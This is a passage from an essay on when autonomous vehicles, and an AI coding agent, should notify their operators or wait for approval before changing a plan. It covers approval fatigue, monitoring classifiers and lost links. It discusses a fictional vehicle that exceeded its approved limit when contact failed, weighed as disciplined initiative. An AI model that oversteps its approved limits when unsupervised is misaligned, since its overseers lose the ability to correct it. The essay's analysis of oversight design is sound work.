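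These were also moves by enemy targets, not changes to a vehicle's plan. A redrawn route might be easier to see than a shifted icon because a whole line changes, but a change of target or arrival time could be harder because nothing on the map may move.

### Overlays, status marks and logs

The simplest way to show a new route is to draw it over the approved one, for example with the approved route in grey and the current one in colour. The operator can then see at a glance where the vehicle has left the approved route and by how much. The grey line should always show the approved route, not the previous version, or a series of small changes would never show up as a large one.

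An overlay of the old and new routes is a poor way to show a change that isn't in the path. If a vehicle will arrive 20 minutes late by the same road, the two lines coincide. When the armed vehicle and the scout in the earlier example swapped roles, both lines stayed on the map and only the labels changed. Operators also need to see the whole team. According to *Extending QGroundControl for Automated Mission Planning of UAVs*, the standard version of that ground-control program showed the waypoints of only one drone at a time, which made missions with several drones hard to monitor. Two lines for each of a dozen vehicles would be hard to read, though, so a display could draw the old route only for vehicles that have departed from it.

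Status marks can show a change of plan in little space. The U.S. Air Force's IMPACT interface for supervising several uncrewed vehicles, developed by Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues, uses marks that change when a task leaves its set range. Suppose a supply run has three marks, for arrival time, battery and distance from the route, and the approved arrival is between 14:00 and 14:30. The arrival mark stays green if the predicted arrival slips from 14:10 to 14:25, but turns red if it slips to 14:35. An operator can check twelve vehicles in a few seconds, and because each measure has its own limit, a low battery still shows when a vehicle is running early.

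A red mark shows only that something is wrong, and the operator still has to find out what and why. A mark could also turn red and then green again while the operator is looking elsewhere, for example if a vehicle enters a restricted area for two minutes. The display should keep the mark red until the operator acknowledges it. The display also can't warn the operator about a village that nobody listed, because it has no mark for that village.

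A log records every change in a table, so that an operator who looked away can catch up. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe two tests of CHEX (Change History Explicit), a log they designed. Selecting a line in the table highlighted the aircraft on a map, and vice versa. Users could also sort the table by aircraft or type of change. In the tests, undergraduates watched a simulated airspace around a warship and reported threatening changes in the aircraft, such as a new course or speed. From time to time they had to spend a minute on mental arithmetic.

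With a map alone, participants in the first test correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had overestimated their ability, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task. A plain list of changes helped, but adding a red circle around each changed aircraft gave no further improvement. Smallman and St. John had expected the circles to clutter the map because they all look the same. On a map with 40 aircraft, people identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the map alone, and 40% faster than with the circles.

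The second test included a replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed, which would let an operator review a ten-minute loss of contact with a vehicle in 30 seconds. People detected 60% of the changes with the replay, the same as without it, because a change is no easier to see when it goes by faster. When the replay also marked each change, they detected nearly 80%, and with CHEX they detected all of them. Smallman and St. John were testing their own design, and they don't give the number of participants in their account.

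A later test by other researchers was much less favourable to CHEX. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), 51 students defended a simulated frigate. They had to classify aircraft by threat, decide which were most urgent, fire missiles and notice when a harmless aircraft turned hostile. Twenty-five of them had CHEX beside the radar screen. This group missed 14.9% of the critical changes, against 13.2% for the students without it, a difference small enough to be chance. But hostile aircraft hit the CHEX group's ship more often, and that group rated the work as more mentally demanding (7.2 out of 10, against 6.3).

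In the same study, 39 other students then had only to spot the critical changes. This time those with CHEX missed fewer changes, responded faster and found the work easier. So the log helped people who had attention to spare, but it hindered the students with more than one task, who most needed help.

The reason was probably not that people looked in the wrong place. In the first experiment, both groups looked at nearly 90% of the aircraft that turned hostile, and did so within 15 seconds of the change. Those with the log were more likely to look at a changed aircraft without realising what had happened. They spent only about 2% of their time looking at the log, compared with 11.5% in the second experiment. The log listed every change, about one every seven seconds, and only eight of the 33 changes in each four-minute scenario mattered.

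The situation of an operator supervising vehicles is usually closer to the first experiment than the second. Their log should leave out small departures or at least list the important ones first, as the 2016 study also suggests. But software that misjudged which departures matter could hide a change of target beneath a list of detours. It is safer for the log to keep every departure but first show those that broke a limit, altered a target or affected somebody else's plan. The study also proposes putting the information on the radar screen, so that people don't have to look away from their main task.

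Newer displays such as FleetScape haven't removed the limit on how much an operator can follow.

### Explaining the reason

An operator who sees an underwater vehicle spiralling upwards may not know whether it has a fault, is coming up for a satellite position fix, or is moving to a safer depth. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) describe a chat program they built to answer questions about such behaviour during a mission. They asked an expert to watch recorded missions and explain aloud what the vehicles were doing, then turned what the expert said into a tree of possible reasons. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, the program compares the tree with the data received so far and gives the reasons that fit, each with high, medium or low confidence.

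They tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked with software for underwater vehicles, seven for each style. The first style gave every possible reason in detail, the second gave only the most likely reason in detail, and the third gave every possible reason briefly. Each person watched three videos and rated, from 1 to 7, how much the explanations had improved their understanding.

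| Style | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| All reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 |

The brief style did significantly better than both others. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. This hurt the single-reason style most, because the program seemed to contradict its earlier explanation. People who had already seen both reasons were less surprised. But by the third video, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so the ranking of the styles might change with longer use.

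The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. The explanations they were given also came from an expert's model of the vehicle, not from the software that made the decision. That lets the method work with any vehicle, but the program can give a sensible reason that isn't the real one.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, analysed responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its mission. Participants chose what had gone wrong from a list and said how confident they were, read the robot's explanation, and then chose again. Some explanations gave the cause, such as low power after heavy work. Others described only what the robot had done, for example that it set off, slowed to a stop and couldn't continue.

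Explanations that gave the cause of the robot's actions made people more accurate and more confident, while a history of the actions without a cause made them only more confident. A notice that reads "slowed at 14:10, left route at 14:12" gives only a history, so an operator might feel well informed but be wrong about why the vehicle left its route. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and knew the true cause each time, but a vehicle in the field will often lack that information.

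Replanning software has a record of its own calculation, which makes its explanation of a change more reliable than an outsider's. When the underwater vehicle in the earlier example switched routes, its notice could have read "stronger current on route A; route B saves energy but doubles the risk of detection", which is short enough for the brief style. The software's information about the world can still be uncertain, so a notice about a blocked road might give "wreck or barricade, medium confidence" as the reason.

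Better explanations may not be enough to persuade owners to let vehicles replan. *The role of adaptive mission planning and control* (Brito, Bose and colleagues, 2012) gives examples of adaptive planning, such as an underwater vehicle that finds a plume and changes course to follow it. Specialists had recognised the benefits for years, but most vehicles still followed scripts. Brito, Lewis and colleagues later surveyed 25 developers and users, with 237 years of experience between them, about what was keeping the technique from moving out of research. They found no clear evidence for any single reason, and linked the preference for scripts to the attitudes of people and organisations. Uncertainty about what a vehicle will do may be one of several obstacles, and it is the one that good notices could reduce.

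### When the notice is late or never arrives

All these designs depend on the notice reaching the operator. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues designed their program for underwater links that are poor but still work during the mission. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues write, too broadly, that underwater vehicles can exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission, because of their limited autonomy and bandwidth. On missions where that is true, the operator will learn about every change only when the vehicle comes back.

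Until notice of the change arrives, the display keeps showing the approved plan as though it were current. Suppose a ground vehicle last reports at 14:00, leaves its route at 14:05 because of a roadblock, and its notice of the change reaches the operator at 14:20. For 15 minutes the operator still sees the approved route. If the console moves the icon along that route at the expected speed, the display is even more misleading, because the vehicle appears to be making progress. The operator might send a second vehicle towards the same roadblock, or approve artillery fire on a wood that the first vehicle is now driving through.

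Silence can mean that the vehicle has nothing to report, that its message was lost, that it is hiding, or that the enemy has destroyed it. To tell these apart, a vehicle can send a short message at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed, that gives its position and the number of the plan it is following. If the console holds plan 1 and the message refers to plan 2, the console can detect that its map is out of date before the new route arrives.

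The display also needs a rule for when to treat silence as a problem. Suppose a vehicle reports every two minutes and the link randomly loses one message in ten. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. After three missed messages, the display could reasonably treat the link as lost and mark the vehicle's plan as unconfirmed. This calculation doesn't apply to jamming, which isn't random and may block every message from the start.

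Regular messages can also reveal a vehicle to an enemy. If the vehicle has to stay hidden, the operator could schedule its reports before it leaves, perhaps one at a bridge and one on arrival. The display can then show "next report due 14:30", so the operator knows that silence is normal until then and a reason to act afterwards.

The operator may also receive only some of the vehicle's messages. In the fictional evacuation, the vehicle sent one message about the detour and another to confirm that it was going ahead. If only the second had arrived, the commander would have known that the vehicle was going ahead, but not that it was taking a detour. If the vehicle numbers its messages, the display can show that one is missing. A better approach is for each message to contain every difference from the approved plan, so that any one of them is enough.

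A late notice can also lead the operator to respond to a plan the vehicle has already replaced. Suppose the vehicle proposes plan 2, gets no reply, and has moved on to plan 3 when the operator's "yes" arrives. The reply has to include the number of the plan the operator was looking at, or the vehicle could take it as agreement to plan 3.

When contact returns after a long gap, the operator needs the net result first. A vehicle that replanned five times may be only two minutes late on a slightly different road. The five changes belong in a log for anyone who wants to know how it got there.

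### Marking old and predicted information

An ordinary icon on a map looks the same whether the vehicle reported its position a second ago or an hour ago. A display can avoid this by using different marks for what the vehicle has reported, what the operator approved and what the console has estimated. The scheme below is one possibility, and none of the experiments above tested it.

| Information | Mark | Label |
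|---|---|---|
| Recent position | Solid icon | Time of the report |
| Old position | Hollow icon, left where the vehicle last reported | Minutes since the report, counting up |
| Predicted position | Dashed icon | The assumption behind it, such as "if still on approved route" |
| Approved plan | Thin grey line | Time of approval |
| Plan reported by the vehicle | Solid coloured line | Plan number and time received |
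| Plan estimated by the console | Dashed coloured line | "Estimate" |

The display can also show how far the vehicle might have gone. The simplest method is to draw a circle around the last reported position:

radius = top speed × time since the last report

After 15 minutes, a ground vehicle that can travel at 20 km/h could be anywhere in a circle extending 5 km from its last known position. The operator can shrink the circle by removing places the vehicle can't reach, such as the far side of a river with no bridge. Removing places outside its approved limits is riskier, because the vehicle may have broken a limit, which the operator most needs to know about.

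For a drone flying at 100 km/h, the circle would have a radius of 25 km after the same 15 minutes, too large to be much use. It would be better to draw the few routes the drone is most likely to be on, such as the approved route, the approved detours and the lost-link route. Each would need a label with the time at which the drone would have switched to it. Drawing them all as dashed lines would at least keep the operator from assuming that the drone is on a particular one.

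These predictions are reliable only if the console has the same instructions as the vehicle. The MQ-9A crew whose emergency route never reached the aircraft could have seen a dashed line leading back to the airfield while the aircraft flew the other way. A console should therefore draw a lost-link route only from instructions that the vehicle has confirmed receiving, and mark any later version as "sent, not confirmed".

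A recent position can also be wrong. If an enemy feeds the vehicle false satellite signals, the vehicle will report a false position with a correct time, and the display will show a solid icon in the wrong place. The display could label each position with its source, such as satellite navigation, the vehicle's own estimate from its speed and heading, or a sighting by another vehicle. If the positions from two sources differ by more than their normal error, the display should show both.

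## When fresh approval should be required

Before the mission, someone has to decide which kinds of plan changes require the vehicle to wait for the operator's answer, because even a notice that describes a change perfectly doesn't settle that.

### Four rules for a changed plan

Under the first rule, "ask and wait", the vehicle sends its new plan to the operator and waits for approval before acting on it, which is called management by consent. Under "ask and proceed unless stopped", a form of management by exception, the vehicle announces the change and when it will happen, and the operator can object before then. Under "act and report", the vehicle changes its plan immediately and then tells the operator. Under "act and log", it changes its plan and records the change, and nobody has to read the record until the mission is over.

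Under ask and wait, a lost message delays the vehicle. Under ask and proceed unless stopped, the operator loses the chance to object, because the vehicle can't distinguish an operator who never received the question from one who has no objection. Designers can reduce this risk by starting the countdown only when the console confirms that the message has arrived, although that doesn't prove that anyone has read it.

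Aviation has a settled example of acting first and reporting afterward. Pilots normally need a new clearance, or permission from a controller, before they leave their approved route or altitude. But airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and can instruct the pilots to climb or descend. U.S. rules allow pilots to follow such an instruction without a new clearance, and they must then tell the controller as soon as possible.

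The exception works because the pilots may have only seconds to act, so asking first would take too long. It is also narrow, because only one kind of event triggers it, the response is a climb or descent, and the aircraft returns to its clearance when the danger has passed. Controllers know the rule in advance, so even if a manoeuvre surprises them, they know it is permitted.

A ground vehicle that swerves around a falling branch meets the same conditions, but the detour in the fictional evacuation does not. That vehicle had already stopped making progress and the casualty was stable, so it had time to request approval, even though its message failed.

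### When a question is worth its cost

Asking costs something. The vehicle may lose time, its transmission may reveal it, and the operator has to stop doing something else. The question is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that on average, which gives a simple rule. Ask when

q × p × L > cost of asking

Here p is the chance that the operator should reject the change, L is the loss if a bad change goes ahead, and q is the chance that the operator catches it.

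Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of changes are bad (p = 0.05), a bad change does 100 units of harm, and each question imposes a burden equal to 2 units of harm. If the operator catches 60% of the bad changes, asking prevents 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average, which is more than the burden. If the operator catches only 30%, asking prevents 1.5 units, so it is not worthwhile. Asking breaks even when the operator catches 40% of the bad changes (q = 0.4).

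L, the loss that a refusal prevents, has to be the loss from the bad change minus the loss from whatever the vehicle would do after a refusal. If the vehicle would then sit in the open under drone surveillance, L may be small or even negative.

The rule also doesn't account for the operator wrongly refusing good changes. Suppose the operator refuses 10% of them and each wrong refusal causes a loss of 10 units. The expected loss from asking then rises by 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 units, to 2.95. Even with q at 0.6, asking prevents only 3 units of harm, so it is barely worthwhile.

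The same arithmetic can help designers choose between the first two rules. Suppose that most of the cost of asking comes from the wait, so the cost under "ask and proceed unless stopped" is only 0.5 units. Suppose also that the operator reads half of the messages too late, which halves q to 0.3. The table shows the average harm prevented minus the cost, with p still at 0.05.

| Loss if a bad change goes ahead | Ask and wait | Ask and proceed unless stopped | Better choice |
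|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.4 | −0.2 | Act, and report or log it |
| 60 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Ask and proceed unless stopped |
| 200 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Ask and wait |

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely for a real mission, and p is especially hard because the changes an operator ought to reject include some that the designers never imagined. The rule is more useful for showing whether new conditions strengthen or weaken the case for asking. It also shows that some changes are still worth asking about when the operator pays little attention, since a large enough loss can outweigh a low q.

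Asking for approval too often can also prevent less harm, because an operator who is tired of questions may catch fewer bad changes. For example, a mission might have ten changes, each with a 5% chance of being bad. Nine are detours with a possible loss of 20 units, and one takes the vehicle into a new area, with a possible loss of 1,000. If the vehicle asks only about the new area and the operator catches 60% of bad changes, the question prevents an average of 30 units of harm and takes operator time worth 2. If the vehicle asks about all ten and the operator catches only 30%, the questions prevent an average of 17.7 units and take operator time worth 20. The ten questions prevent less harm than the single question even before counting the operator's time.

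The last example depends on the assumption that more questions lower q. Experiments and data on software agents provide some evidence for this.

### Why people consent to the wrong thing

Pilots have long worked with automation that needs their consent before it acts. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, studied how well they could judge its proposed actions. Thirty pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances. Each descent contained a conflict, sometimes because the clearance had incompatible goals and sometimes because the automation carried out a sensible clearance in an inappropriate way.

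The pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. High trust in air traffic control also made detection worse, as did low trust in the automation, although one might expect suspicious pilots to check more carefully.

Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a later review of cockpit research for the U.S. Air Force, that pilots tend to look at the instruments that would confirm what they expect. This works badly when the automation does something they don't expect. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. Pilots often don't check for the deletion or notice it.

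A vehicle's question can hide a change in the same way. Suppose a supply vehicle with two deliveries asks to take a longer road around a flooded bridge. The operator sees that the road is safe and agrees, but the longer road uses so much energy that the new plan drops the second delivery. The operator has checked the road and missed the more important change. Giving the operator more time would help, but the question also has to mention the dropped delivery first.

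In one simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In the decision rule, that makes q only about 0.75, even for pilots who looked at the right page.

### How often to prompt the operator

Olson's pilots faced one conflict per descent, but an operator with several vehicles receives many proposals in succession. A series of experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how often they should arrive.

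*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes a simulated mission in which an operator used several uncrewed vehicles to find, track and destroy enemy targets. Whenever a planning program found a better schedule, a button lit up green and an alert sounded. The operator could compare the new schedule with the current one and accept, reject or try to modify it. In the first experiment, the prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Faster prompting raised the operators' workload and lowered overall system performance. About 35% of the participants said the planner frustrated them, and at least a third ignored the prompts. Operators who followed the prompts performed better and had less to do than those who ignored them.

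A second experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), let operators use a dial to set the interval between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. The 29 participants were aged 18 to 31, and about a third had military experience. Each flew three 15-minute missions, one starting at each of the original intervals.

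| Starting interval | Average interval over the mission | Operators who never touched the dial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 8 of 29 |

People tended to stay near the setting they were given. On average they slowed the fast prompts and sped up the slow ones, perhaps because two minutes without a prompt was boring. Their workload was the same whatever the starting interval, which suggests the dial helped them manage it.

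But the starting interval between prompts still affected the results. Operators who began at 30 seconds found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time than those who began at 45 or 120 seconds. The number of hostile targets destroyed was highest when operators began at 45 seconds. Being able to adjust the interval didn't improve performance overall.

The cause is harder to identify. The starting interval did not significantly affect how often operators opened the new schedules, and the average interval they chose didn't correlate with any measure of performance. One plausible explanation is that the light and sound interrupted operators at the start of the mission, before they had settled on their own interval. For designers, a default setting matters even if the operator can change it.

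Neither experiment measured q. The planner offered schedules that it rated as better, and nobody counted how often an operator accepted a bad one. Both experiments show that the harm from frequent questions goes beyond the few seconds each one takes, but they can't show how much worse people become at catching mistakes.

In the simulated system that *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes, the vehicles could swap tasks among themselves or refuel early without asking, but they needed the operator's approval to change the task list or launch a weapon. Operators improved the system's performance by up to 50% when they guided the planner, for example by sending vehicles to search where they thought targets were hiding. They didn't significantly improve tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.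 So q probably depends a great deal on what the operator is asked. Asking which of four drones should refuel first, for example, is likely to waste a question.

Free swapping would be riskier outside a simulation, because it could also permit the earlier exchange between a scout and an armed escort.

### What users of software agents approve

Better evidence on q comes from a different field. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that by default Claude Code asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, and that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of these requests at the time, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 97% by August 2026, according to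 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would approve too. To measure how carefully people review requests, somebody has to insert commands that they ought to reject. The blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic ran such a test, and people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

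In the worked example, where a question costs 2 and p is 0.05, the possible loss that makes a question worth asking rises from about 235 when q is 0.17 to 800 when q is 0.05. By that measure, the first 50 questions more than tripled the loss needed to justify asking.

These figures support the claim that many questions lower q, but they have limits. People who reach their fiftieth request may be doing different work from people near the start. A dangerous command can look much like a safe one, whereas a map of a drone flying over a town is easier to judge. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to find that people were poor reviewers. It sells the automatic alternative, in which a program called a classifier reviews each command, and it reports that business customers who use this mode finish about 25% more pieces of work. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its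 rate didn't fall during a session.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve the small requests by reflex. That is plausible, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because plans are larger and more a matter of taste. If the inference is right, a vehicle should ask for approval of its whole changed plan at once, rather than of each waypoint separately.

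Experienced users also move away from approving things in advance. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, that share rises above 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. They seem to be replacing ask and wait with something closer to act and report, with a person watching. A programmer can often undo the agent's work afterwards, but an operator usually can't undo what a vehicle has done and may not be able to watch it either.

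A classifier for vehicles would be a second program that checks each new plan. It could catch changes that break a written rule without much computation. If it took over the routine checks, the operator would have fewer questions to answer and might pay more attention to them. But an alert person would still have to catch the flight over the unlisted village, because the classifier couldn't.

### Choosing the triggers

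If questions are limited, designers have to choose which events justify one. The table shows whether each of five proposed triggers would make the vehicle ask in the four invented missions used earlier to test what an approval covers.

| Trigger | Two-minute detour around a tree | Drone's new route over a village | Armed escort swapped with the scout | Ammunition for the lost outpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
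| More than 5% extra travel time | No, on an hour's drive | Only if the new route is long enough | No | No |
| Irreversible step | No | No | No | Yes, before unloading |
| New target or area | No | Yes, if the approved area covered only the farmland | Only if the weapon had its own approved area | No |
| Broken assumption | Only if "clear track" is on the list | Yes, if "no air defences" is on the list | Yes, if "scout's camera works" is on the list | Only if the vehicle can detect that the soldiers have left |
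| Effect on another unit | No | No | Yes, if the plan records whom the escort protects | No |

A percentage threshold is easy to set and explain, but a small percentage can be a serious change on a long trip. Five percent of a ten-hour voyage is half an hour, which could be enough to miss a tide or a rendezvous. A single cut-off also treats 4.9% and 5.1% as completely different. The software in *Extending QGroundControl for Automated Mission Planning of UAVs* avoids this by giving each operator a profile with two values for each risk, such as height above the ground or time out of contact. The risk counts as 100% at one value and 0% beyond the other. A vehicle could log changes near the safe end, report those in the middle and ask for approval of those near the dangerous end.

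A vehicle should ask for fresh approval before taking an irreversible step because the operator can't correct it later. Suppose a drone has 50 minutes of battery left and is 20 minutes from base, and its new plan takes it directly away. After 15 more minutes, it will be 35 minutes from base with 35 minutes of battery, so it must turn back by then to reach base. If it asks now, the operator has 15 minutes to answer. The vehicle should therefore ask when it plans the step, and wait for an answer before taking it.

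The case for making the vehicle ask and wait is clearest when it would attack a new target or enter a new area. The possible loss is large, and such changes should be rare enough not to tire the operator. For an attack, the law also limits how far an earlier judgement can cover a new target. Areas are hard to draw well, because a boundary so tight that every detour crosses it will trigger constant requests, and one wide enough to include the village won't trigger a request when the vehicle goes there.

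Requiring fresh approval when an assumption fails covers more of the four cases than any other trigger, if someone has written the assumptions down and the vehicle can check them. This trigger can also produce useless questions, like the one about the tree, so planners should ask the operator before launch which assumptions affected the choice of plan.

When a new plan affects another unit, it is also unclear whom to ask for approval. If a vehicle will reach a handover point 25 minutes late, its operator may accept the new plan, but the commander of the waiting soldiers knows whether they can stay there. The vehicle should at least report the delay to both.

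*Extending QGroundControl* suggests a rough order of importance for changes to a plan. Its software measures how different plans are, to avoid showing the operator several that are nearly identical. It gives the most weight to which vehicle does which task, and the least to flight profiles, such as whether a drone flies fast or saves fuel. A rule for fresh approval could follow that order, so that the system reports a change of speed but asks the operator before reassigning a task.

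A run of small changes may also be a reason to ask for fresh approval, since it suggests that the plan no longer fits the situation, even if no single change is serious. Claude Code has a similar rule and goes back to asking the user if its classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session.

Combining the triggers makes sense for most missions. The vehicle would request approval and wait before it takes on a new target, enters a new area, moves a weapon closer to people or does anything irreversible. It would request approval but proceed unless stopped when an important assumption fails, provided the operator can still reverse the change. It would report delays that affect somebody else and log the rest. The operator would get few requests, but this works only when the vehicle can reach them.

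### When the operator can't answer

If the link is down, q is zero and asking achieves nothing, but the vehicle can wait in case the link returns. In the worked example, asking prevented 3 units of harm at a q of 0.6. If there is a 50% chance that contact will return within five minutes, waiting that long prevents 1.5 units on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. If the link is still down after five minutes and the chance for the next five is only 10%, waiting again prevents 0.3 units on average and is probably not worthwhile. An operator can give this as an instruction, such as "wait five minutes, then act".

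A vehicle that has just driven into a dead zone can also go back to where its radio worked. The vehicle in the evacuation story didn't try this. Suppose it was travelling at 10 km/h and had last had a signal 400 metres back. The round trip would have taken almost five minutes, longer than the detour's delay of a little over four, so going back to ask would have been worse for the casualty than a wrong answer about the time. But if the signal had been only 100 metres back, the round trip would have taken just over a minute, and the commander could have answered before the vehicle left the track.

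If nobody answers a request for approval, the vehicle can stop, return or continue the old plan. Stopping suits a ground vehicle under cover, but it is impossible for an aeroplane and dangerous where the enemy can see the vehicle. Returning means that the cargo doesn't arrive, and the way back may be blocked or too long. The vehicles in the MIT simulation could continue the old plan when they lost contact with the ground station. This is a good choice when only the link has failed, because the vehicle still does what everyone expects. It is useless if the road is gone, and harmful if the reason for the mission no longer exists.

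The fourth option is to act within wider authority, as the fictional vehicle did when its message failed. Hepworth and colleagues describe this as a failsafe mode "at a higher level of autonomy". They regard it as disciplined initiative, a subordinate's duty to act for the commander's purpose when circumstances change.

The commander who set the limit expected to be available, and may have wanted to be asked at 5% only because asking would take little time. When asking means a long wait, a different limit is reasonable. The wait also matters more when the vehicle is carrying a casualty who needs surgery than when it is carrying ammunition.

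The danger is that the vehicle gets more freedom when nobody can correct it. An enemy who knows about the mode can trigger it with a jammer, then block a road to choose the vehicle's detour. A radio fault would trigger it too. The mode also weakens the original 5% limit, which would apply only where the radio works.

An enemy can also exploit the other options by cutting contact, which halts a vehicle that always stops in response and turns back one that always returns. Planners therefore have to choose the response that would do the least damage if an enemy triggered it. For a supply run that may be turning back, but for an evacuation it is more likely to be going on.

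Wider authority is easier to defend if it comes with a second limit, set in advance. The commander could have said "ask me at 5%, and if you can't reach me after two minutes, go up to 10% on your own". The vehicle could then have taken the detour with the commander's permission. Such an order should widen the limits on route and time but not those on targets or the use of force, because losing the radio doesn't make an unexamined target any safer to attack.

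The order can also name a second person who may answer. In the story, medical staff at the field hospital where the vehicle was heading could have judged whether the casualty could stand a delay, but they might not have known which roads the enemy was watching. A deputy's answer counts only if the commander gave the deputy that authority beforehand.

### Approval after the fact

The commander's message in the story, "Detour approved", arrived when the vehicle was already partway around the tree. It was a real approval of the rest of the detour, because the commander could still have ordered the vehicle to stop or turn back. It was not an approval of the part already driven, because the commander could no longer change that part and could only accept it.

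One simple test of whether an approval authorises an act is whether a refusal would still have made a difference. If the vehicle is three-quarters of the way around when the message arrives, turning back would take longer than finishing. No sensible commander would refuse, so the approval is close to a formality.

The law lets a person ratify a contract that someone else made on their behalf without authority, and they are then bound as though they had agreed from the start. This works because a contract's effects are legal, and people can decide to treat them as having begun earlier. But a detour has physical effects, and the casualty was exposed to a higher risk of breakdown on that track whether or not anyone later agreed to it. Ratification suits an attack even less, because approval is meant to make someone consider the people nearby before the weapon goes off.

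Hepworth and colleagues take a more generous view. They write that the commander "formally confirms the deviation", and compare the exchange with what people would expect in an all-human team. Officers back subordinates who broke an order for good reasons, and this teaches everyone how much initiative the officer wants. A vehicle's designers could use such decisions too, for example by raising a limit that commanders always waive.

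A commander who approves a detour after the vehicle has taken it knows more about how the decision turned out. The commander sent the approval while the vehicle was still moving, and the casualty was stable at the last report. If the detour had led into an ambush, the vehicle would have made the same choice on the same information, but the commander would probably not have approved it. A fair review has to judge the choice by what the vehicle had detected when it left the track.

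Routinely accepting results above the limit also raises it in practice. If a commander accepts 7% today, 8% next week and 9% after that, the vehicle's crew and developers will reasonably conclude that the 5% limit doesn't mean much, even though the commander may never have decided to change it. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is a warning, because a late approval takes even less effort than an early one and there is less to gain from refusing.

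A pilot who obeys a collision-avoidance instruction doesn't need fresh approval, because the rule permitted the departure before the flight. The pilot reports it only to inform the controller. A vehicle acting under the "go up to 10%" order wouldn't need fresh approval either. When a departure wasn't permitted in advance, a later approval can cover only what the vehicle has yet to do.

The log should record an unapproved departure separately from any later approval. An entry such as "detour approved" would mislead an investigator. A more useful entry would be "left track 14:22 without approval; commander informed 14:25; remainder approved 14:26", which shows who decided what and that only the rest of the detour was still undecided when the commander approved it.
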